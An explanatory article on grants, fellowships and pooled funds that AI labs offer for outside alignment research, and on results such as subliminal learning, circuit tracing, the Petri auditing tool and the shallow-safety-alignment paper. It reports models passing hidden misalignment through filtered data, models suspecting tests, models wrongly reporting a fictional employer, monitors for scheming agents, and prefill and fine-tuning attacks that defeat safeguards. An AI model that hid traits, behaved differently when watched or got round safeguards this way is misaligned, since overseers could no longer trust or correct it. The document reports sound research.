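# Grants and fellowships that frontier AI labs fund for outside alignment research

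## What the programs are and what they offer

Several companies that build advanced AI systems fund outside research on how to make those systems safe. They offer research grants, fellowships and free computing, and they contribute to shared funds. Two programs of roughly $10 million each started in late 2023, one from OpenAI and one from an industry body that OpenAI belongs to. By the end of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab had started their own programs.

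A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI research arm, which makes Gemini). Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly.

Much of the difficulty lies in checking a model's answers. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2023 program, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether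 that code was safe to run.

Alignment is one part of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse, computer security and the behaviour of many AI systems acting together. The labs rarely separate the two in their funding, and most of the programs below also fund some safety research outside alignment.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives two reasons for a company with its own alignment staff to fund outside researchers. First, labs have the advantage in research that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing, which independent researchers can seldom get, but they often have no such advantage in theoretical and exploratory work. Outsiders can also pursue ideas that fit no company's roadmap. Second, if today's dominant methods fail on more capable systems, the field will need approaches developed independently of them.

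Anthropic's stated reason for its fellowship has more to do with people than ideas. At launch, it wrote that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in safety work but unsure how to move into it, and that it had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. These are the funders' own explanations, but recruiting and reputation are also possible motives, and both are consistent with all the terms described below.

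### The four forms of support

In an external program, a lab pays for, or supplies resources to, research by people it does not employ. A direct grant is money that a lab awards to a university group, a nonprofit or an individual for a project the lab selects. A fellowship pays a person to do research for a fixed period, usually full-time and, in most lab programs, under a mentor from the lab. A pooled fund has several contributors, and a government body or nonprofit often chooses the projects. Compute credits are free or subsidised use of a lab's models or of computing hardware.

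Computing credits are useful because experiments on large AI models can cost as much as the researcher's salary. For the same reason, most fellowships and some grants include a computing budget. Labs also use these terms loosely. OpenAI called a grant to a student a "fellowship", and Anthropic has used the word for jobs inside the company.

### Direct grants: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI announced the $10 million Fast Grants program in December 2023 as part of its Superalignment project, which sought ways for people to control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It launched the program "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, but did not say how they split the cost. In a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, one reader claimed, without giving a source, that at least half the money came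 from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. OpenAI therefore spent at most $10 million, and possibly much less.

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* for between $100,000 and $2 million. The whole budget would have covered between five and a hundred grants, depending on their size. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people new to the subject. The program page listed a deadline of 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of closing, which is very quick for research funding.

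OpenAI named three research directions in particular:

- **Weak-to-strong generalization.** People will be weak supervisors of systems more capable than they are. Researchers study how a strong model behaves after learning from a weaker supervisor, and whether they can control what it picks up.
- **Interpretability.** This is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. One application OpenAI suggested was a lie detector for AI.
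- **Scalable oversight.** Researchers use AI systems to help people evaluate the output of other AI systems on complex tasks.

The list was open-ended. OpenAI also mentioned honesty, robustness to adversarial inputs, and whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer.

OpenAI asked little of its grantees. In its answers to applicants' questions, it asked for a brief email each quarter and expected grantees to publish their results or otherwise make them public at the end of the grant. It planned to hold office hours and invite grantees to a Slack workspace with OpenAI researchers and other alignment researchers, but it would not supervise their work.

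Graduate students could apply separately for the OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, which paid $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the research half directly to the student instead of through the university, so that the student would decide how to spend it. Students who needed more computing could apply for an ordinary grant. Because students stayed at their universities and had no assigned mentor, the fellowship was closer to a small direct grant than to the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI set up later.

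### Fellowships: the Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in late 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Applications closed on 20 January 2025, and the first cohort began in March. Fellows worked full-time for six months with an Anthropic researcher as mentor, but were not Anthropic employees. Anthropic paid each fellow $2,100 a week with access to benefits, and budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, data from human participants and other research costs. Over six months, each fellow received roughly $55,000, and the research budget was about $60,000 per fellow.

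Anthropic aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research, though anyone could apply. Applicants needed a strong technical background, good Python programming and permission to work in the United States or Britain. Mentors led projects in five areas. Two of these, scalable oversight and interpretability, were also part of OpenAI's program. The third was adversarial robustness and AI control, meaning methods that keep a system safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The fourth was "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study how the misbehaviour arises. The fifth was AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Anthropic wanted every fellow to produce a research paper as first or joint first author by the end of the pilot.

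Jan Leike was one of the potential mentors. OpenAI had listed him a year earlier as a contributor to its Fast Grants announcement. Few people design these programs, and some of them have done it at more than one lab.

Anthropic has since shortened the fellowship and raised the pay. In its posting for cohorts starting from July 2026, it offered safety fellows four months at $3,850 a week, with a possible extension, and about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, that comes to around $66,000 in pay and $60,000 for computing, slightly more in total than six months cost Anthropic in 2025. Fellows in Britain received £2,310 a week, about a fifth less at 2026 exchange rates. Canada had joined the list of eligible countries. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so most researchers elsewhere cannot take part unless they arrange their own right to work in one of the three eligible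 countries.

Anthropic has expanded the program from a pilot to several cohorts a year, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025. According to the call for the January 2027 cohort, which has a deadline of 18 October, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. Candidates don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience.

USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students at the University of Southern California, listed AI safety as only one of the program's five tracks for January 2027. The others were AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, the last at the company's Anthropic Institute. The systems and reinforcement learning tracks are not obviously safety research. For the economics and policy track, Anthropic advertised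 $4,615 a week, or about $240,000 a year. Counting all Anthropic fellows therefore now overstates how many people in the program do alignment research, and the gap will grow if the newer tracks do.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot fellowship on 6 April 2026. It runs for just under five months, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI said it would notify successful candidates by 25 July.

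The priority areas are broader than those of the Fast Grants and include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and severe misuse. OpenAI invited applicants from social science, cybersecurity and human-computer interaction as well as computer science, and said it would put research ability ahead of credentials. Each fellow has an OpenAI mentor and should finish with a substantial piece of work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI provides computing support and a monthly stipend, with the amount given in the application form.

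OpenAI gives its fellows credits for its API, the interface through which outside programmers send requests to its models and pay by use, but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic similarly tells applicants that fellows will mainly use public APIs and open-source models. Fellows in both programs therefore work largely with tools that any paying customer could use, and the lab pays for them. Fellows also get regular attention from the lab's researchers, which customers cannot buy.

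### Residencies and the edge of the category

Late in 2026 Anthropic adapted the fellowship for senior people. The Anthropic Residency is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers who want to move into work on advanced AI. Anthropic does not require a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. Residents are paid at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000, which comes to about $40,000 for six weeks at the lowest rate and $250,000 for six months at the highest. *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a listing on the jobs site Jobmeerkat, gives £265,000 to £375,000 a year for the British version. Applications closed on 22 November 2026.

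Residents count as outside researchers mainly because their contracts are temporary. They work on problems that Anthropic researchers have outlined, and each has a mentor, a computing budget and time set aside for study. Anthropic also promises them work with frontier models. It prefers residents to work from its San Francisco offices, whereas fellows work from home or from shared workspaces outside the company.

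Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role is even further from outside research and has little in common with the Fellows Program besides the name. The posting offers specialists in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law $100,000 to $167,000 to spend four months inside the company testing and improving Claude's abilities in their own fields, with access to internal evaluation tools. Anthropic mentions AI safety as one of the subjects, but most of the work described is product research with expert help.

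### Pooled funds

The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023, is the oldest of the pooled funds. Its corporate backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, these companies and four philanthropic donors contributed just over $10 million in total. The donors were Schmidt Sciences (another of Eric Schmidt's organisations), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

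The same announcement lists 11 recipients, including universities, nonprofits and private firms, that share more than $5 million, an average of a little over $450,000 each. They were chosen from over 100 proposals. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, so not all of the projects are alignment research. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, received money to build monitors that detect when an AI agent is scheming, which is clearly alignment research. The California Institute of Technology's project, on detecting biological threats that mimic known proteins, falls outside the field.

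The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government's science and technology department, created the Alignment Project to fund independent alignment research around the world. The fund exceeds £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million, or a fifth of the total), and the other backers include Anthropic, public bodies and philanthropies. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients may also get computing resources and expert advice. The research extends beyond machine learning to computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography.

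The Institute's selection process was already running before OpenAI contributed. OpenAI says its money only allowed more of the already reviewed projects to go ahead, and did not create a new process or influence the existing one. Of the large programs, this is the one where the company's role is closest to only providing money.

Google DeepMind's main program is a joint funding call, announced on 11 June 2026 in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*. It offers up to $10 million from Google DeepMind and three partners: Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British government funder). Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is also supporting the call. None of them has said how much each is paying.

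The call concerns what happens when very large numbers of AI agents, built by different organisations, negotiate and trade. Each agent might be safe in isolation while the group behaves in ways nobody intended. Google DeepMind set out four research areas: realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces; how networks of agents develop new abilities or fail; the security of the protocols that agents use to establish identity and reputation; and monitoring and controlling populations of agents. Only the last is close to alignment in the ordinary sense, though the first two could support it.

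The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* supports projects lasting one to two years in two tiers, one for up to $300,000 and the other for $300,000 to $1 million. Academic and independent researchers anywhere could apply until 8 August 2026, and the partners planned to announce the awards that autumn.

Google and DeepMind have a long history of funding university research. DeepMind funded professorships, including a chair of machine learning at Cambridge, and scholarships for graduate students. Google has a long-running PhD fellowship and makes research awards to faculty. These schemes support computer science and machine learning in general. Recipients may choose to work on alignment, but neither company set up the schemes for that purpose, so counting them as alignment funding would badly inflate the total.

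### Compute credits: Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service that customers use to further train open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (24 August 2026), the company offered researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on these models. The suggested topics include safeguards that survive later tampering, how training on one harmful task can cause bad behaviour across many others, and reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

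In its *Safety Research Grants* guide, Thinking Machines Lab asked applicants for a one-page summary, the researchers' CVs and contact details by 25 September, and planned to review proposals within a week. It judges proposals on relevance, feasibility, simplicity and, for projects that propose a new test, whether the test measures what its designers think it does. Support and scheduled check-ins last up to six months.

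Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) is more detailed than the legal conditions of the other programs. The company chooses participants at its sole discretion, credits expire after 12 months, and government employees cannot apply unless they work at an accredited academic institution. The company also attaches conditions to publication and does not pay overhead, the percentage that universities usually add to a grant to cover buildings and administration. A university that normally charges overhead must waive it, find the money elsewhere or turn the grant down.

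Thinking Machines values the $50,000 credit at its own prices, so the grant probably costs the company less than a researcher would pay for the same service. Recipients also can't use the credit to hire anyone, as they could with cash.

### Intermediaries

Outside organisations do much of the daily work of these programs. Fellows deal most often with Constellation, which runs a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. Anthropic calls Constellation the official recruiting partner for its Fellows Program. Constellation takes applications through its website, manages the interviews, and lets fellows work in its Berkeley building. OpenAI also offers its fellows space there and directs applicants' questions to a Constellation email address.

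For grants, the intermediary is usually a philanthropic body. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, while the AI Security Institute directs the funding. Schmidt Sciences manages operations for the multi-agent call. The AI Safety Fund began with an outside manager, the Meridian Institute. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes Meridian's grant-making arm as the fund's independent administrator. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which the fund's corporate donors founded, took over management.

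Intermediaries differ in how much they decide. Constellation handles applications for a program whose research priorities and mentors come from Anthropic, while the AI Security Institute directs a fund that it designed.

### Company money and the OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still oversees the company. The Foundation also makes grants, which can be much larger than the figures above. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that its first round under the new name went to more than 200 organisations, few of them concerned with technology. A youth orchestra in Pittsburgh, for example, received $90,000. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to reduce the risks of AI, but as of December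 2025 it had not said how fast it would spend the money.

Some of that $25 billion may eventually reach alignment researchers. The $40.5 million was for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, so it doesn't count as alignment funding. OpenAI's for-profit arm also makes grants outside alignment. The same week, it invited proposals for $2 million of research on AI and mental health.

The table lists the terms of the alignment and safety programs. Any total budget includes money from philanthropies and governments as well as from the labs.

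| Program | Funder | Form | Amount | Length | Who selects | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt | Direct grant | $100,000–$2M each; $10M in total | Varies | OpenAI | Cash, Slack group, office hours |
| Superalignment Fellowship (2023) | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt | Direct grant to a graduate student | $150,000 | 1 year | OpenAI | $75,000 stipend; $75,000 for computing and research |
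| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort (2025) | Anthropic | Fellowship | $2,100 a week; about $10,000 a month for research | 6 months | Anthropic | Stipend, mentor, research budget, shared workspace |
| Anthropic Fellows, safety track (from July 2026) | Anthropic | Fellowship | $3,850 a week; about $15,000 a month for computing | 4 months | Anthropic; Constellation manages applications and interviews | Stipend, mentor, computing budget, shared workspace |
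| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026–27) | OpenAI | Fellowship | Monthly stipend | Just under 5 months | OpenAI | Stipend, mentor, API credits, workspace; no internal access |
| Anthropic Residency (2026) | Anthropic | Fellowship for senior people | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months | Anthropic | Pay, mentor, frontier models, computing budget |
| Multi-agent safety call (2026) | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA, Google.org | Pooled fund | Up to $1M each; up to $10M in total | 1–2 years | The partners; Schmidt Sciences manages operations | Cash |
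| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropies | Pooled fund | Over $10M in total | Varies | Meridian Institute at first; Frontier Model Forum since 2025 | Cash |
| The Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Pooled fund | £50,000–£1M each; over £27M in total | Varies | UK AI Security Institute | Cash; optional computing and expert support |
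| Safety Research Grants (2026) | Thinking Machines Lab | Compute credits | Up to $50,000 in credits | Credits last 12 months; support up to 6 months | Thinking Machines Lab | Tinker credits, model access, check-ins |

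## The case that the programs are real research support

The view that the programs are research support is based on the labs' stated reasons for them. OpenAI says it wants ideas that its own staff would be unlikely to pursue, and Anthropic says it wants to bring capable people into the field.

When OpenAI announced its contribution to the Alignment Project in February 2026, it argued that labs "do not retain a comparative advantage" in "many kinds of useful inquiry." Comparative advantage depends on what someone gives up by doing one job instead of another. A researcher at OpenAI who spends a year on a proof in complexity theory gives up a year of experiments on unreleased models, which almost nobody else can run. A mathematician at a university gives up much less and may be better at the proof.

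OpenAI also asked for "uncorrelated" work, meaning approaches that would not all fail for the same reason. A lab that funds outsiders for this reason is protecting itself against its own mistakes. Suppose five teams develop five safety techniques, and all five assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. If that assumption fails in more capable models, so do all five techniques. A sixth approach that doesn't rely on the assumption is worth having even if it performs worse today.

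Many researchers want to do such work. The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen, in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. The number of applications is better evidence of demand for money than of a supply of good ideas, but expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals before the Institute chose among them.

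When Anthropic launched the fellowship, it cited about a dozen outside collaborations and concluded from them that supporting technically able people in their first safety projects, whatever their previous experience, speeds up its own safety work. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, one of these collaborations, tested whether a less informed judge gets closer to the truth after hearing two models argue. Another studied cases in which a model's explanation of its answer leaves out what influenced it. A stipend lets fellows leave a job, a mentor helps them avoid beginners' mistakes, and a computing budget pays for experiments they could not otherwise afford.

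Evidence for Anthropic's argument does little to support OpenAI's, and vice versa. Anthropic's depends on whether newcomers finish good research within a few months. OpenAI's depends on whether outsiders produce ideas that the labs' own staff would have been unlikely to pursue, which could take years to become clear. Nearly all the available evidence is about Anthropic's argument.

### How many fellows publish

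Anthropic says that over 65% of the more than 200 participants in its Fellows Program have published work from their fellowship. In a notice at the University of Chicago, it also advertised that over 80% of fellows in an earlier cohort produced papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* identifies that cohort as the first, which had places for 10 to 15 people. With so few fellows, each one changes the rate by seven to ten percentage points.

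The lower figure covers everyone since early 2025, including recent fellows who have had little time to write up their results, let alone publish them, so it does not show that the program has got worse. A small number of such fellows would account for the whole gap. For example, if 80% of fellows eventually publish but 38 of 200 are too recent to have finished anything, the overall rate would be 65%.

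The program has also changed. Fellows now have less time, and some work on machine-learning systems or economic policy, which may not naturally lead to a research paper. The two figures also count slightly different things. "Produced papers" could include a manuscript that was never published, while Anthropic's examples of "published work" include software. Anthropic could resolve this by giving the rate for each cohort a year after it ended, but it has published only the overall figure.

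Two-thirds is still a good rate for a program that requires neither a doctorate nor previous research. But it is a share of fellows and doesn't show how many papers they produced, because several fellows often work on one project and each is counted separately.

### Subliminal learning

Companies often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. A company that distrusts the teacher can filter that text first, but Anthropic fellows found that filtering may not be enough.

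Cloud and colleagues first described the effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) breaks the experiment into four steps. Researchers give the teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its responses to unrelated requests. They then train the student model on those requests and responses, and ask it about subjects connected with the trait. Subliminal learning has occurred if the student shares the trait.

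The fellows got their strongest effect when the teacher wrote sequences of numbers. A later team repeated this version in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They instructed a copy of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to love cats and asked it for number sequences. They filtered out any visible reference to the trait, so a person reading the training data would have seen only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 examples and asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

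Anthropic reports that misalignment passes from a teacher model to a student model in the same way as a harmless trait like a fondness for cats. A developer could therefore check a misaligned model's output, find nothing wrong, and still pass on the misalignment by training another model on that output.

The fellows tied the effect to teacher and student starting from the same base model, and supported this with a mathematical argument, simplified here. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of that movement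 with d is proportional to the squared length of Jd, which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition on families of small models whose training histories are public. It compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the trait. A run counted only if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control. The table shows how often that happened and the typical size of the increase when it did.

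| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Even in the pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order, where the results were weak, they were too frequent to be luck. In those pairs, 5,010 runs beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. Anthropic still says on its program page that the effect "only occurs when teacher and student share the same base model", which is now too strong a claim, though transfer between different models is far weaker.

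Tang and colleagues also found that part of the hidden signal can be as simple as a preference for some numbers over others. They built artificial sequences that copied how often the teacher used each number but ignored the order. These sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in a second model family, OLMo.

Other teams have taken the finding further. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains it through steering vectors, directions that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and the student learns one that points the same way. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a setting where the student never sees the teacher's text. The student trains on its own answers, which a second model scores, and the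 scores alone can pass on the second model's hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studies the effect beyond text. Other groups repeated, corrected and extended the fellows' result within about a year and a half, which is better evidence of its value than its publication.

### Open-source circuit tracing

Two other fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, led the development of public software for tracing some of the steps by which a language model arrives at its next word. Anthropic researchers had already worked out the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the software's release on 29 May 2025, about ten weeks after the first cohort was due to start.

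Single neurons inside a language model can rarely be interpreted on their own, because each responds to many unrelated concepts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers get round this with a transcoder, an auxiliary model trained to imitate one component of each layer. The transcoder takes the same input as the component and must predict its output through a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. There are often 32 times as many features as dimensions in the input. With so many features available, each tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as the end of a plural noun phrase.

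An attribution graph shows how the active features combine on one prompt. It has a node for each piece of the prompt, each active feature and each likely next word. An arrow from one node to another shows how strongly the first directly pushes the second up or down. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher can follow the arrows from "Dallas" through features related to Texas to "Austin".

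The arrows are exact because the software simplifies the model by freezing its attention pattern and some scaling steps at the values they had for that prompt. The attention pattern determines how much each word draws on earlier words. With these fixed, each feature depends on earlier features by simple addition and multiplication, and one backward pass through the model gives the effect of every earlier node on the chosen one. The full graph is too dense to read, so the software removes nodes and arrows with little influence. The user labels what remains and can test an interpretation by forcing a feature to a new value and checking whether the model's answer changes.

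Because the simplification freezes the attention pattern, the graph cannot show why the model attended to one word over another. Transcoders also imitate the model imperfectly, and the graph puts whatever they miss into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. In their part of a joint post by researchers from several organisations on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that error nodes often block the path a researcher wants to trace.

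They also point out that a graph shows how a model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task miss this and show what looks like a table of memorised sums. The method is therefore good at suggesting explanations, which researchers have to check in other ways.

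The fellows' own contribution was to make the method easy to use. Earlier open-source work had stopped at models of 2 billion parameters, and circuit-tracer handles 14 billion. Older tools needed a purpose-built dataset, but circuit-tracer needs only one prompt, and users can run it in a web browser without special hardware. By the time of the joint post, they had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the library to study whether models of up to 14 billion parameters plan ahead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used the same kind of graph to look for patterns that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones.

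EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released its own version of the method independently, so the world would probably have had one without the fellowship.

### Petri and rapid response

Fellows also helped build Petri, an open-source program that tests how AI models behave. To test whether a model will resort to blackmail, for example, someone has to invent a situation, write emails and documents to make it convincing, run the model and read the transcripts. Anthropic designed Petri to automate most of this. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and it can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy and other faults, so people can read the worst ones first.

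In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about whether it was being tested, which makes its score harder to trust, and that there were too few scenarios to catch many unusual behaviours. In the transcripts, some models tried to report their fictional employer for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

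The next version, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), tried to make it harder for models to notice they were being tested. It rewrote unrealistic scenarios and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. It also added 70 new scenarios, for a total of 181. On Claude models, the two realism measures together produced a median drop of 47% in how often the models said they were being tested. Unspoken suspicion may have fallen less, but nobody has measured it. One drawback was that some models overlooked the temptations, because the new scenarios hid them among ordinary material.

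Petri has had more practical use than most research software. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute tested Sonnet 4.5 with evaluations built on a pre-release version, and later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation, so that other companies would trust the results. (Meridian Labs is separate from the Meridian Institute, which used to run the AI Safety Fund.)

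Anthropic's Fellows Program deserves only part of the credit for Petri. Anthropic was already using automated auditors on its own models, and it says Petri came out of both the Fellows Program and MATS, an independent program that trains alignment researchers.

One fellow's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, went directly into a product. New jailbreaks appear constantly, and according to Anthropic, the fellow developed a way to block whole classes of dangerous ones after seeing only a handful of examples. This method, called rapid response, became a key part of the company's ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections for models that could help someone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Outsiders can examine and run Petri's code, but they have to take Anthropic's word for how much rapid response contributes to its safeguards.

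### What the grants have produced

Much less is known about the results of direct grants. OpenAI has published no account of who received the $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, how much each recipient got, or what resulted. Grantees reported their progress to OpenAI by email, and nobody had to collect their published results in one place. Outsiders have to piece the record together from university news pages and the acknowledgements in papers.

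The university pages mostly record awards. Washington University in St. Louis' *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*, for example, announces a $133,000 grant to Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist there. The sum is close to the cost of one Anthropic fellow. Ho planned to study when people can usefully supervise models that are more capable than they are, a version of the weak-to-strong problem. The university compares this to chess, where a weak player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, whose games reach positions the weak player will never see. The announcement came at the start of the project, so it contains no findings.

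Acknowledgements show that at least one influential paper received Fast Grants funding. That paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's response. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal is safe as long as it does so, but if an attacker supplies the first few words of a harmful answer, the model often continues it.

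The first of the researchers' two remedies was to train Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When an attacker supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model complied 42% of the time and the retrained model 3%. With 40 tokens, the figures were 57% and 4.5%. Another attack, which searches automatically for text that defeats the safeguards, still worked 18% of the time on one benchmark, down from 37%. The model's general usefulness barely suffered, with its win rate in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

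The second remedy protects a model that customers are allowed to train further. Such training can remove safeguards, sometimes by accident. The researchers changed the training objective to penalize drift from the original, safe model, strongly for the first five tokens of a response and weakly after that. Ordinary training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 89%, but with the new objective it reached only 4.6%. The model still learned legitimate tasks about as well as it did with ordinary training, though it scored 37% rather than 42% on school mathematics problems.

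The paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and researchers still use its central idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures a new training method by how far into a response the safety effect lasts, and finds it about three times stronger overall than a standard method. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also cites the paper.

OpenAI can claim only part of the credit for this success. Its grant supported two of the eight authors, one of whom also had a Princeton fellowship. Two other authors had separate grants, and Princeton and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing. The paper came out in June 2024, less than four months after applications for Fast Grants closed, so the work may well have started before the grant money arrived.

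The public record for the AI Safety Fund includes recipients' names and project titles, but the Frontier Model Forum has not published an account of what the fund's first or second group of grants produced. The Forum names all 11 recipients in the second group. Among them, FAR.AI set out to measure the gap between models' safeguards and what attackers can do. The University of Illinois was to assess the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that operate computers, and the University of Toronto was to study how groups of AI agents punish rule-breakers. Some recipients may well have published good work, but a reader would have to search for each paper and could connect it to the fund only if the paper mentioned the grant.

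### What publication counts leave out

A publication rate shows that people finished something. This is useful to know about a program that takes on newcomers, since many might have finished nothing. But the rate gives Petri the same weight as a paper nobody reads, and it leaves out instructive failures and whatever fellows learned and used in later work.

The cost is also missing. At the rates in Anthropic's postings, 200 safety fellowships would cost roughly $23 million to $25 million in stipends and research budgets, or a little under $200,000 for each fellow who published. That excludes the time of Anthropic's mentors, which may be worth more than the stipends or the research budgets, because the mentors would otherwise be doing research themselves.

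Use by other people is a better measure of research than publication. A government institute that builds its tests on Petri, or an independent team that spends months probing subliminal learning, has judged the work worth its time. Other people have used or built on all the fellows' projects described above, though in the case of rapid response, those people were at Anthropic. Anthropic also chose to advertise these projects, so they show what the program can produce at its best but are little evidence of what the typical fellow's paper is like.

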